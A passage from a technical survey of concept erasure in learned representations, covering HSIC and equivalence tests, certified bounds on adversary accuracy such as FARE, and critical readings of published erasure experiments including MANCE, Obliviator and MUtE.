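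Researchers commonly set the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth σ to the median distance between pairs of vectors. In many dimensions, this can make HSIC very weak at detecting nonlinear signals. Suppose the vectors have 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates with variance 1, and the label is the sign of the product of two of them. Almost all pairs are between 37 and 41 apart. Over that narrow range the Gaussian kernel behaves almost like a dot product, so HSIC mostly compares the class means, which are equal here. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 185,000 examples per class. With the squared dot product as the kernel, which responds to products of coordinates, it would take about 2,400. The problem is less extreme in real representations because they vary mostly along a few directions, but a report of an HSIC test that fails to reject should still give the kernel, the bandwidth and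 the result of the same test on a planted nonlinear signal.

### A case with both probes and a direct test

Simai and colleagues ran both kinds of check on the same erased vectors. Their eraser is an encoder that compresses each vector into a code of 512 numbers, which is the edited representation. A decoder reconstructs the original vector from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain it, and training penalises any HSIC between code and label.

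They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of the concept, the code contains no concept information and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of all other content, and it does not show that training achieves perfect reconstruction or exact independence. On the biographies data, with gender accuracy at about 56%, a classifier predicted profession from the code with 74% accuracy, compared with about 56% and 61% for two versions of the best competing method.

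The paper's main text treats 56%, the figure quoted in the first section, as chance for gender. But its appendix gives the more common gender's share as 53.7%, so a probe that scores 56% shows about 2.3 points of leakage.

#### Strongest of three, best of five

The main probe is a network with five hidden layers. Simai and colleagues trained each probe three times from different starting weights and recorded the highest accuracy. They also trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported only the run with the best trade-off, measured as task accuracy minus concept accuracy, summed over the evaluated settings.

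The two choices push the reported leakage in opposite directions. The highest of three normally distributed scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so keeping the strongest probe raises the estimate, as a cautious check should. The lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. If leakage had a standard deviation of one point across seeds and task accuracy did not vary, the reported eraser would on average show 1.2 points less leakage than a typical one. Someone who releases only the selected eraser may fairly report its leakage, but should remeasure it on new examples because part of its advantage may be luck.

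#### What other probes found

Simai and colleagues also tried three other probes on each code. The second and third columns are for race, inferred from dialect, in two tweet datasets named after their original tasks.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, "mention" tweets | Race, "sentiment" tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
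| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

They conclude that their main findings do not depend on the type of probe. This is hard to reconcile with the results on the mention tweets, where the network found 2.8 points of leakage and the nearest-neighbour rule found 7.2. The nearest-neighbour rule is one of the simplest classifiers, with two settings to try, so 7.2 points can't be taken as an upper bound on the leakage an adversary could find.

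A second experiment, on steering a language model away from toxic text, gives stronger evidence that fresh probes can miss information that is still present. Simai and colleagues edited the model's internal states with a known method that matches the means and covariances of the toxic and non-toxic groups. The accuracy of fresh probes at recognising toxicity fell from 86.8% on the unedited states to 71.3% on the edited ones. The edit has an exact inverse, so it cannot have removed any information. When they applied the inverse, fresh probes reached 84.9% accuracy.

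#### The direct test

Simai and colleagues then computed HSIC between code and concept on held-out tweets, with a Gaussian kernel on the codes. They tested at the 5% level with 500 shuffles and repeated the test on 20 non-overlapping subsamples of each size. The table shows how many of the 20 tests rejected independence.

| Tweets | Vectors | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
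| Mention | Unedited | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mention | Erased | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment | Unedited | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment | Erased | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Getting 0 rejections in 20 tests is weak evidence that no concept information remains, though a study that stopped at 1,000 examples could have reported that the test always detected the concept before erasure and never after it. A true rejection rate of 13.9% would produce no rejections in 20 tests 5% of the time (0.861<sup>20</sup> = 0.05), so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 14%, whereas a code with no concept information would have a rate of 5%.

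A small, constant leak would also produce about this sequence. For weak signals, the signal term in the power formula grows in proportion to the sample size. If the power is 65% at 5,000 examples (about 13 rejections out of 20), as in the mention tweets, the formula predicts 20% at 2,000 (about 4 rejections) and 11% at 1,000 (about 2). When the formula predicts two rejections, there is about a one in ten chance of seeing none. At 10,000 examples, the test would almost always reject.

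Simai and colleagues say that independence is only partly rejected at 5,000 examples and that the remaining dependence "takes thousands of samples to detect". The second statement is accurate, but the 20 subsamples together are much stronger evidence of dependence than any one of them. If code and concept were independent, each test would reject 5% of the time, and 10 or more rejections out of 20 would occur about once in 100 million experiments. At 2,000 examples there were 4 rejections, and 4 or more would occur only 1.6% of the time. Assuming the tweets are independent of each other, both codes still contain concept information.

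On the sentiment tweets, the direct test found dependence that barely shows in the accuracies. All three probes scored within a percentage point of always guessing the majority class, and the nearest-neighbour rule scored below that baseline. Accuracy can miss leakage when the classes are unbalanced, and here 63% of the examples belong to one class.

The paper also reports that held-out HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on the mention tweets and 67 on the sentiment tweets. For a small difference in means, HSIC is proportional to Ψ², so a fall by a factor of 84 shrinks the distance between the classes by a factor of only about 9. A linear rule that was right 99% of the time before such a change would still be right 60% of the time afterwards. HSIC also depends on scale. The paper proves that with a fixed kernel, shrinking all the vectors towards zero drives HSIC to zero without removing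 any information, so its eraser rescales each code to unit length before computing the penalty.

### Independence up to a margin

All these tests take independence as the null hypothesis, so they can provide evidence of dependence but not of its absence. They also miss the signal in the earlier example with ten billion cells, as any procedure must with 10,000 examples. Two related kinds of test can't show that little dependence remains either. *Fast Non-Parametric Tests of Relative Dependency and Similarity* (2016) presents a test of whether one pair of variables is more strongly dependent than another, which could show that erasure reduced the dependence. *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations* (Dette and Kroll, 2024) presents a test of whether dependence exceeds a threshold. It measures dependence by distance correlation, which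 runs from 0 to 1, is zero only under independence, and is closely related to HSIC. Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the dependence is large enough to matter, but failing to reject it doesn't show that the dependence is small.

Statisticians have also developed equivalence tests for independence. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the dependence is at least as large as the margin. Shuffling the labels simulates exact independence, so it can't calibrate them.

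- Ostrovski (2026), in *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, covers two variables that each take a limited number of values. This does not fit 768-dimensional vectors, but it could apply to a probe's predictions and the true labels, or to clusters of vectors and the labels.
- *Testing for practically significant dependencies in high dimensions* (2022) tests whether every pairwise dependence among many variables is below a threshold. It would miss a label that depends on a product of coordinates but on no single one.
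- Liu and Gandy test whether two distributions are closer than a margin in maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two balanced classes, MMD² is 8 times HSIC with the label kernel used above, so this amounts to testing near-independence.

Liu and Gandy compare two versions of their test. The first uses a normal approximation and has high power, but it gives too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small. The second uses the bootstrap and keeps its error rate at the intended level, but has lower power. An erasure study needs a small margin and must avoid false findings of absence, so the second version seems the better choice. Liu and Gandy also suggest setting the margin to the smallest effect that the test could detect with a chosen power. Like other margins based on noise, this one does not establish how much leakage is harmless.

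Translating a margin on MMD into accuracy is harder. In the example with 768 independent coordinates and the median bandwidth, a five-point linear leak produces an MMD of about 0.005, while a label given by the sign of a product of two coordinates produces about 0.0006. A margin just below 0.005 would therefore exclude the linear leak but admit the second representation, from which an adversary could recover the concept every time. The population with ten billion cells also has an MMD close to zero, so an equivalence test can correctly conclude that the MMD is within the margin even though the best possible accuracy is 100%.

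## Upper bounds that hold for every classifier

Unlike the tests so far, a certificate gives an upper bound on a*, the best accuracy any classifier could reach, with a stated confidence such as 95%. No useful bound exists for arbitrary vectors from an arbitrary population, so every certificate restricts either the vectors or the population.

Most of the methods come from fair representation learning, where the owner of a dataset encodes it so that nobody who uses the encoded data can discriminate against a group, even on purpose.

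### Balanced accuracy and disparity

Certificates usually bound balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracies on the two classes. A constant guess gets all of one class right and all of the other wrong, so it scores 50% however unbalanced the classes are. Balanced accuracy therefore detects leakage that plain accuracy can miss. For example, the unbalanced probe in the section on confidence intervals had accuracy exactly at chance but balanced accuracy of about 56%.

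Fairness research more often reports disparity, the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. A lender's classifier that approves 60% of men and 50% of women has a disparity of ten points. It could also serve as a guess at gender, with "approved" read as "man", and its balanced accuracy would be (60% + 50%)/2 = 55%. For any yes/no classifier g,

$$\text{disparity}(g) = |2\,\mathrm{BA}(g) - 1|.$$

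If no classifier can predict the concept with a balanced accuracy above S, no classifier, whatever its purpose, can have a disparity above 2S − 1.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that disparity also equals the absolute covariance between the prediction and the concept, divided by the variance of the concept. LEACE makes this covariance zero for linear functions of the vector, at least on the data used to fit it, but a certificate has to bound it for every yes/no function of the vector.

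### How FARE computes a certificate

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) restricts the encoder, the function that produces the representation. It uses a decision tree to sort inputs into k cells, and every input in a cell gets the same representation. One cell in a six-cell tree contained people older than 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science. A classifier can't distinguish two people in the same cell, so with three cells, for example, there are only 2³ = 8 possible yes/no classifiers.

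The best adversary looks up which concept value is more typical of each cell. Let p(i) be the share of all examples in cell i, q<sub>i</sub>(s) the share of that cell's examples with concept value s, and q(s) the overall share with that value. The best balanced accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{BA}^* = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(i)\,\max\!\left(\frac{q_i(0)}{2q(0)},\ \frac{q_i(1)}{2q(1)}\right).$$

These shares are unknown, but a researcher can bound all of them with a finite sample:

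1. Fit the tree on the training examples.
2. Bound the overall shares q(0) and q(1) with a Clopper-Pearson interval. The training examples are safe to use again here, because the overall shares do not depend on the tree.
3. On validation examples that played no part in fitting the tree, compute an upper limit t<sub>i</sub> for each cell's maximum. Dividing the error allowance by k makes all the limits hold at once.
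4. On the test examples, average the limits t<sub>i</sub> over the cells in which the examples fall. Add an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality, because the test set only estimates the cell sizes. The result is S*, an upper bound on BA*.
5. Report T* = 2S* − 1, which bounds the disparity of every downstream classifier.

Jovanović and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error in total, with 0.5% for step 2, 4% for step 3 and 0.5% for step 4.

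This example uses three cells, 2,400 validation examples and 2,400 test examples. For brevity, it assumes that the two concept values are known to be equally common, so step 2 is unnecessary and its error allowance goes to step 3.

| Cell | Validation examples | Examples with the commoner value | Share | Upper limit t<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 600 | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| 2 | 800 | 440 | 55.0% | 59.3% |
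| 3 | 400 | 240 | 60.0% | 65.9% |

If the test examples fall into the cells in the same proportions, the average limit is 57.5%. The allowance in step 4 adds 0.4 points, so S* is 57.9% and T* is 15.8 points. Using the observed shares directly would give 53.3% and 6.7 points.

Most of the difference comes from uncertainty about the cells, which grows with the number of cells because each one has fewer examples. If the cells are equal in size and contain no concept information, then for S* to be about 52%, a researcher typically needs around 20,000 validation examples with three cells, 83,000 with ten and 1.2 million with 100. By comparison, an equivalence test of one probe with a two-point margin needs about 6,760 test examples.

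### Certified values and their cost

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on two sets of US census records, with sex as the concept and predicting income above $50,000 as the task. The California set has 165,546 training and 18,395 test examples, and the national set has 1,429,070 training and 158,786 test examples. A third dataset, of health records, has 174,732 training and 43,683 test examples, and its concept is whether a patient is over 60. They took the validation examples from the training sets.

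The next table shows how task accuracy and the certificate changed with the maximum number of cells. The tree was weighted almost entirely toward hiding the concept in one setting and mostly toward the task in the other.

| Largest number of cells | Task accuracy, concept-hiding tree | T* | Task accuracy, task-focused tree | T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 2.8 points | 78.6% | 13.8 points |
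| 8 | 77.3% | 4.1 points | 80.2% | 16.3 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 8.2 points | 81.2% | 30.3 points |

A T* of 2.8 points means no adversary has a balanced accuracy above 51.4%, while a T* of 30.3 points allows up to 65.2%. Across the main experiments, the most accurate FARE models came within 1.5 points of the task accuracy on unencoded data, but those models had the loosest certificates.

On the health data, Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 more classifiers on one encoding, half of them to discriminate as much as possible. All stayed below the certified bound of 39.1 points, which is a useful check on the calculation. However, a bound that high still allows an adversary to identify the age group with almost 70% balanced accuracy.

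Accuracy fell more on tasks that the tree had not been fitted to. When the encoded health records were used to predict arthritis and spinal conditions, accuracy was 74.4% with a certificate of 55 points and 69.5% with a certificate of 12. This matters because erasure aims to preserve information for uses not specified in advance.

The 95% confidence applies to a single encoder chosen without looking at its certificate. Jovanović and colleagues plot the best results from many settings, and the confidence for the best of many certificates may be lower. Dividing the error allowance by the number of encoders would correct for this selection, and with 100 encoders of 50 cells each, it would widen the intervals by about a third.

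### Five requirements for a practical certificate

Jovanović and colleagues list five requirements, which earlier methods failed in different ways.

| Requirement | How earlier methods fell short |
|---|---|
| The bound holds with high probability for the sample in hand | Some bounds hold only on average over possible samples |
| It holds for a finite sample | Many methods bound disparity by the best adversary's accuracy, then approximate that adversary with a trained network |
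| It assumes nothing about the population | Some bounds require a mixture of normal distributions, or a known density |
| It covers every downstream classifier | Some cover only kernel classifiers, or only functions that change slowly |
| Experiments on real data give a value below the maximum of 100 points | Most papers never computed a value |

The second failure also affects the usual check on erasure, which uses a trained probe in place of the best classifier. FARE meets all five requirements because it restricts the encoder, which the data owner controls. But the fifth requirement is weak. In some of the health experiments, T* was 73 points, which meets the requirement but allows an adversary to reach 86.5% balanced accuracy.

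### Certificates from a known density

If the probability density of the representation is known for each group, the best adversary is also known. It picks the group with the higher density at each point. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) makes this calculation possible by building encoders from normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that give the exact density of their outputs if the density of their inputs is known. The method trains one flow for each group and pushes the two output distributions together, so the encoder needs each person's group as an input.

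The remaining statistical problem is to estimate the accuracy of one known classifier. By their formula, about 5,500 samples per group are enough to bound the best balanced accuracy to within two points with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of dimensions.

The input densities are usually unknown and must be estimated. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each estimated density is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event), the true disparity bound is at most ε higher than the calculated one. But they could not calculate ε in their experiments. Jovanović and colleagues object that estimating a density with guaranteed accuracy requires assumptions about the population, such as smoothness.

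Balunović and colleagues therefore checked their bounds by attacking the encodings. On the Adult census dataset, the bound was 61.1% and the strongest attack reached 59.6%. When they attacked an adversarially trained encoder, the type of adversary used in training scored 50.0%, but another attacker that added a simple preprocessing step scored 85.2%. Task accuracy was 84.4% with the flows and 85.9% with the adversarially trained encoder.

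The narrow gap between 59.6% and 61.1% suggests that the density estimate was good. But an attack can only disprove a bound, so this evidence has the same weakness as a failed probe. The records also had few features, and Balunović and colleagues say the effects of poor density estimates are largely unexplored, particularly in high dimensions.

### High-confidence guarantees that assume the best adversary

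Two methods let the user choose the disparity limit and confidence level in advance, then return either an encoder or a notice that none was found. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) limits the mutual information between representation and concept, because low mutual information implies low disparity for every classifier. On the Adult data, limiting disparity to 20 points required mutual information below about 0.0044. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, would allow about 0.018 nats, so this limit was stricter than necessary. The resulting classifiers had disparities near zero but predicted income relatively poorly.

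They then relaxed the limit to 0.32, more than 70 times its earlier value, while setting a stricter disparity target of eight points. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds.

The 2025 method replaces mutual information with an adversary trained to predict the concept. It measures the adversary's disparity on held-out data and returns the encoder only if the upper end of a confidence interval is below the chosen limit. Luo and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the adversary is the best possible one. In practice they use a trained network, so the interval accounts for the sampling gap but not the training and family gaps.

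Across three datasets, with 20 training sets for each limit, the 2025 method exceeded the chosen limit at most 10% of the time, as intended. But those violations were also measured with trained classifiers, so a signal that such classifiers miss would not have counted. Luo and colleagues describe FARE's certificates as loose, often several times larger than the target limit. That is fair, but FARE's certificates bound every classifier, while the bound from Luo and colleagues depends on an assumption that a researcher checking an erasure can't verify. Luo and colleagues name concept erasure as a possible extension.

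### Adding noise

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) prove in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* that the problem of the ten billion cells can arise with any encoder that gives every input a distinct output. They prevent it by adding random noise after the encoder, which makes nearby outputs overlap.

Their auditor estimates each group's density by placing a normal distribution around every encoded training example, and assigns each new vector to the group with the higher density. Suppose that no encoded vector is longer than B, that the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and that the sample has n<sub>0</sub> and n<sub>1</sub> examples of the two groups. The best possible disparity then exceeds the auditor's disparity by at most

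$$2\,e^{B^2/2\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right)$$

on average over samples. The number of dimensions does not appear, but the ratio B/σ matters enormously. With 3,600 examples per group, the formula gives 11 points for B/σ = 1 and nothing useful for B/σ = 3. With a million per group, it gives 0.7 and 36 points.

Jovanović and colleagues also object that the bound holds only on average and that finding the largest possible output of a neural network encoder is computationally intractable. The second objection would not apply to vectors that a language model has rescaled to a standard length, since B is then known.

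In the experiments, noise helped even where the formula gives no guarantee. On a synthetic dataset of two spiral sheets, the auditors for two adversarial methods measured disparities of four and five points, but later classifiers reached disparities of about 80 points. With noise, the auditor measured eight points and later classifiers reached 13, but the encoding reconstructed the data much less accurately. On Adult, Gitiaux and Rangwala used noise with σ = 0.015. With that noise and the dataset's 34,000 training examples, their formula gives a useful bound only if no encoded vector is longer than about 0.04.

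### Randomised encoders

An encoder can also be random in a way that guarantees a bound without any data. Suppose that for any two inputs, the probability of producing a given output differs by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. This is the condition used in local differential privacy, a method for collecting data without learning much about any one person. Averaging over the people in each group preserves the cap, so the two groups' probabilities p<sub>0</sub>(z) and p<sub>1</sub>(z) of any output z also differ by at most that factor. The larger of the two is then at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>) of their sum, and adding up over all outputs gives

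$$\mathrm{BA}^* = \frac12\sum_z \max\big(p_0(z),\,p_1(z)\big) \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

At ε = 0.1, no classifier can have a balanced accuracy above 52.5%, whatever the population and however much data the adversary has.

The bound is general because the condition applies to every pair of inputs, but this also makes the encoding nearly useless. The 52.5% cap also applies to any other two-valued property, including the ones the researcher wants to keep. Noise that hid only the concept would have to depend on how the two groups differ, so the researcher would again need to know or estimate their distributions.

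The protection also weakens when an adversary sees several encodings of the same person. With ten independently randomised encodings, the factors multiply, ε becomes 1, and the cap rises to 73%.

Adding normal noise gives a similar bound without data. If no vector is longer than B, no classifier can exceed a balanced accuracy of Φ(B/σ) on any two-valued property. This bound is 84% when σ equals B, and lowering it to 52.5% requires σ to be about 16 times B. The formula of Gitiaux and Rangwala is more useful because it uses data to show that the concept in particular is hard to recover, even when the noise could leave other properties recoverable.

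### What this would cost for language-model vectors

The experiments behind these certificates used tables of personal records, synthetic shapes and photographs of faces, rather than vectors from a language model. FARE's calculation would work on any vectors first sorted into cells, for example by clustering. Jovanović and colleagues tried this on the California census data, with between 2 and 500 clusters. Both the measured disparities and the certificates were much worse than with trees, because the clustering ignored the concept. Clustering might do better after an eraser has removed the strongest signal, though a nonlinear trace of the concept could still separate the clusters.

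The amount of data is a harder problem. With validation and test sets the size of those Avitan and colleagues used, three clean cells of equal size would typically give a T* of about 11 points, and 100 cells would make the certificate almost useless. Even a choice among 100 cells carries at most 6.6 bits, so the original 768 numbers would lose nearly all their detail. Putting such a coarse vector back into the model would probably disrupt far more than the concept.

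A certificate covers only what the adversary can see, so it is much easier to obtain when little is released. Suppose a company uses erased vectors to screen job applications and reveals only a yes or no for each applicant. An adversary can do no better than use that answer or its reverse as a guess at gender, so an ordinary confidence interval for the difference between men's and women's acceptance rates is a certificate. If the true rates are both 50%, about 5,000 applicants, half of each gender, would typically bound the difference at four percentage points. The bound would not cover the vectors, so anyone with access to them might still recover gender.

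## What published erasure experiments have shown

The experiments below judge erasure by training probes rather than computing certificates. Their test sets range from 300 to almost 100,000 examples, but test set size matters less than how the researchers trained the probe and which result they chose to report.

### An adversary at chance

Avitan and colleagues train a new probe after erasure, a practice they take from *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018). Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to turn tweets into vectors and to predict from each vector either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. At the same time, they trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the author's race, gender or age from the same vectors, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. They then froze the first network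 and trained an attacker from scratch, with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same examples.

They scored both on 10,000 tweets, balanced so that chance was 50%:

| Attribute and task | Attacker, no adversarial training | Adversary, at the end of training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Race, mention | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
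| Gender, mention | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Age, mention | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's column is calculated by subtracting the differences reported in the paper. (For race and sentiment, the paper's text gives 49.0% instead of 51.0%.) Gender was practically gone as measured by the adversary, but adversarial training had removed only 1.6 of the original 10.1 points of leakage as measured by the attacker.

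The training gap caused the difference. The family gap can't explain it, because the two networks had the same architecture, and sampling error can't either, because seven points is about ten standard errors on a test set of this size. The adversary scored near chance because training kept changing the vectors to defeat it, so it was never the best network of its type for the final vectors. More test data would not have helped, because with 10,000 tweets the adversary's score on race and sentiment already passes an equivalence test with a margin of two points, whether the score is 49.0% or 51.0%.

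The attacker's 56.0% accuracy probably also underestimated the leakage, because the attacker had learned from the same tweets that the first network had been trained to protect. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, its accuracy was 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Each reduced leakage somewhat, but none removed it.

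The gender and age tweets came from only 436 users, so the effective sample was smaller than 10,000. If each user contributed about 23 test tweets and the correlation between them was 0.2, the test set was equivalent to about 1,850 independent examples. The 58.5% for gender would still be seven standard errors above chance, enough to show that gender information was present, but the same loss of precision could undermine a claim that it was absent.

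### Concepts correlated with something worth keeping

Chance accuracy is not always the right target for a probe after erasure, because the erased concept may be correlated with the task the model is supposed to perform. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) studies such concepts. If gender and profession labels agree 80% of the time in a dataset, a probe can predict gender with 80% accuracy from any representation that records the profession perfectly, even if gender itself caused nothing in the vector.

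Kumar and colleagues used adversarial training to remove a concept from a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody", which are more common in contradictions. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level set by this correlation, which was above 50%. They point out that successful removal would produce this result, but that the result does not show that removal succeeded.

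They also prove that an eraser can make a concept undetectable to its own probe without removing it. In a simple case, the representation is one number, equal to profession (+1 or −1) plus 0.2 times gender (+1 or −1), with the two independent. The four possible values are 1.2, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2, so the number determines gender completely. Yet a linear probe with its threshold at zero predicts gender correctly exactly half the time, the same as if the number recorded only profession. Under their assumptions, adversarial training can even favor an encoder that mixes in the concept, because this separates the task's classes by a wider margin.

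Their other theorem concerns INLP, an erasure method that repeatedly trains a linear probe for the concept and removes the direction the probe uses. Even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly, the probe will also give weight to task features if they correlate with the concept in the hardest examples. INLP then removes some task information along with the concept, and enough rounds can destroy all the information in the vector.

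One experiment applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept, which a good eraser should leave unchanged. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation between the task and concept labels, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early did not prevent harm. When the labels agreed 80% of the time and INLP was stopped as accuracy began to drop, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure.

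Kumar and colleagues object to how Elazar and Goldberg measured failure, because a vector can contain information that the classifier does not use. They prefer to compare a classifier's accuracy on examples where the usual correlation does not hold with that of a classifier that never used the concept. Their measure is better if the concern is biased decisions, but an attacker's accuracy is more relevant if the vectors will be released, because unused information still matters in that case.

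### MANCE and the half-point rule

In 2026, Avitan and colleagues ran the largest of these evaluations, with 119 settings. The 39 text settings pair each of 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The 80 image settings cover 40 attributes of faces in the CelebA photograph collection, such as smiling or wearing a hat, each with two sets of other attributes to preserve. Each text setting had 2,400 test examples and each image setting had 300.

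Their eraser, MANCE, edits the vectors over 60 rounds. In each round it moves every vector to make a probe's prediction of the concept less confident, but only along directions in which the nearest unedited vectors also vary. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a step called CovMatch, which removes two directions in which the classes differ most in variance. To limit the damage, the researchers cap the accuracy a probe may lose on a control concept, such as profession when the target is gender.

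With a budget of five points, MANCE++ stayed within budget in 38 text settings and reached chance by the half-point rule in 34 of them. LEACE alone reached chance in 5 of 39.

#### What the rule can detect

On 2,400 examples, half a percentage point is about half a standard error, so a probe that guesses at random on clean, balanced vectors will usually fall outside the band. On 300 images, the band covers only scores within one correct answer of chance. The table gives the probability of an "at chance" verdict for balanced classes, assuming the probes at different steps make unrelated errors.

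| Probe | 2,400 test examples | 300 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random, one step | 39% | 14% |
| Guesses at random, best of 5 steps | 92% | 52% |
| True accuracy 52%, one step | 7% | 11% |
| True accuracy 52%, best of 20 steps | 75% | 90% |
| Always gives the majority class | 100% | 100% |

The rows for several steps matter because the researchers reported whichever step within the damage budget scored closest to chance on the test examples. A probe with two points of true leakage would rarely score within the band on a single attempt, but it could easily do so in one of 20. Successive steps are similar and share the same test examples, so the effect is smaller than in the table, but it still makes a finding of absence more likely.

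The tightest margin a perfect score can support is 1.7 points with 2,400 examples and 4.7 points with 300. If the researcher has picked the best of 60 steps, correcting for 60 looks widens these margins to about 3.2 and 8.9 points.

#### Probes that learned nothing

In the last row of the table, which uses the strictest budget and the least-correlated attributes as controls, MANCE++ kept 39 image attributes within budget, and probes for 34 of them scored exactly the majority baseline. With balanced classes, a randomly guessing probe would tie exactly only 4.6% of the time. Choosing among many steps could produce many exact ties, but LEACE has only one step, and its probes tied exactly on 12 of the 40 attributes, including baldness, double chins and moustaches, which most faces lack. The most likely explanation is that probes trained on 1,200 images often gave the same answer for every image.

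Similarly, in the text results, four different erasers all left a deviation of exactly +0.3 points on the sycophancy labels for Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. Four probes that always gave the same answer would agree this closely, which would be unlikely if they were guessing.

In one pair of results, a probe missed gender information that remained after erasure. On Gemma 3 12B, the probe scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the share of the majority class, but 60.6% after LEACE and CovMatch together. CovMatch only removes directions from the output of LEACE, so it cannot add information about gender. The information that allowed the 60.6% score was therefore already in the LEACE output. Allowing for sampling error, a classifier could have reached at least 59% on that output.

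The test probe's design makes such misses more likely. It has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the probe that MANCE uses to guide its edits has 512 hidden units and trains for 800. The erasure is therefore tested against a weaker probe than the one it has already defeated. Following Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the strongest available probe would make the test probe the stronger of the two.

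The probe also learns from the examples used to fit the eraser, which can hide a remaining difference between the population means, as the section on shuffled labels explained. By the calculation in that section, fitting the eraser on only 1,200 images in 768 dimensions would leave the means about 1.6 standard deviations apart, enough for the best linear rule to reach 79% accuracy. Real image vectors don't fit the calculation's assumptions exactly, and a nonlinear probe might detect other traces of the concept, but a probe score at chance would not rule out a remaining difference between the means.

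#### What the control concepts imply

The image results also support the point about correlated concepts. In CelebA, being male and wearing lipstick have a correlation of about −0.8. When the controls were unrelated attributes, MANCE++ brought "male" exactly to the majority baseline. When the controls were lipstick, heavy makeup and similar attributes, the best step within a five-point budget still left 37.3 points of leakage, the same as LEACE. Leakage remained because erasing sex while preserving lipstick is close to a contradiction.

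On the biographies, however, Avitan and colleagues report that MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance for 12 of 13 models, while profession accuracy fell by no more than five points. They also note that profession is strongly correlated with gender in this dataset. If a probe can still predict profession about as well as before, its predictions should reveal something about gender. Checking this would take one extra calculation, and results from another eraser, described below, suggest it would be worthwhile.

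The paper states that its preservation results cover only the control concepts the researchers chose. This is in addition to the caveat in the first section about its fixed probe protocol.

### LEACE, INLP and Obliviator in the same comparison

LEACE guards only against linear predictors, and a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover almost all of the concept information. For sycophancy in Mistral 7B, the probe still scored 92.0% after LEACE, while always guessing the majority class would score 55.1%. INLP, which also targets linear information, left 13.7 points on average across the text settings with a five-point budget.

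These numbers are strong evidence that concept information is present. They are less useful for the cases that look clean. After LEACE, probe accuracy was at chance in five text settings, but in at least one of them, the Gemma example, the probe missed information that was still there.

Obliviator, a 2025 method by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, targets nonlinear information. It trains an encoder to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between vector and concept, then refines the result with a kernel method. In the rerun by Avitan and colleagues, it reached chance in 13 of 39 text settings at the strictest budget, but two of their tables would support quite different verdicts on the method. One lists 13 settings as within budget, with an average leakage of 0.0 points. The other lists all 39 as within budget, with an average leakage of 4.3 points and 13 settings at chance.

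Averages can also mislead because the paper reports signed deviations, so positive and negative ones cancel. With unrelated controls and a five-point budget, Obliviator's average on images was −0.4 points, which looks like chance, but for the attribute "attractive" the probe scored 12 points below the majority baseline. That is about four standard errors on 300 images, and an equivalence test on that attribute would have failed at any sensible margin. The average absolute deviation would be a safer summary.

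### MUtE: a large test set and a leak in the fairness results

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses much more test data. The method predicts the concept value of each vector, then applies a transformation specific to that value, so that all classes end up with approximately the same distribution. The stated goal is full independence of the vectors from the concept. The evaluation covers gender in word vectors (6,599 test examples), gender in the biographies (98,344), race in tweets (7,996) and religion in online comments (9,058). Each accuracy is an average over five runs.

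Saillenfest also chose the number of editing steps, but did so on validation data, stopping when a probe's accuracy levelled off at the majority baseline. This avoids choosing a lucky result on the test set, although the stopping rule still favours the point at which that type of probe fails.

After erasure, a small neural network predicted gender from the biographies with 53.2% accuracy (±0.4) and race from the tweets with 50.2% (±0.4). About 54% of the biographies belong to the majority gender. There are enough biographies that sampling error is only about 0.16 points, so the test set could support a much narrower margin than the ones above.

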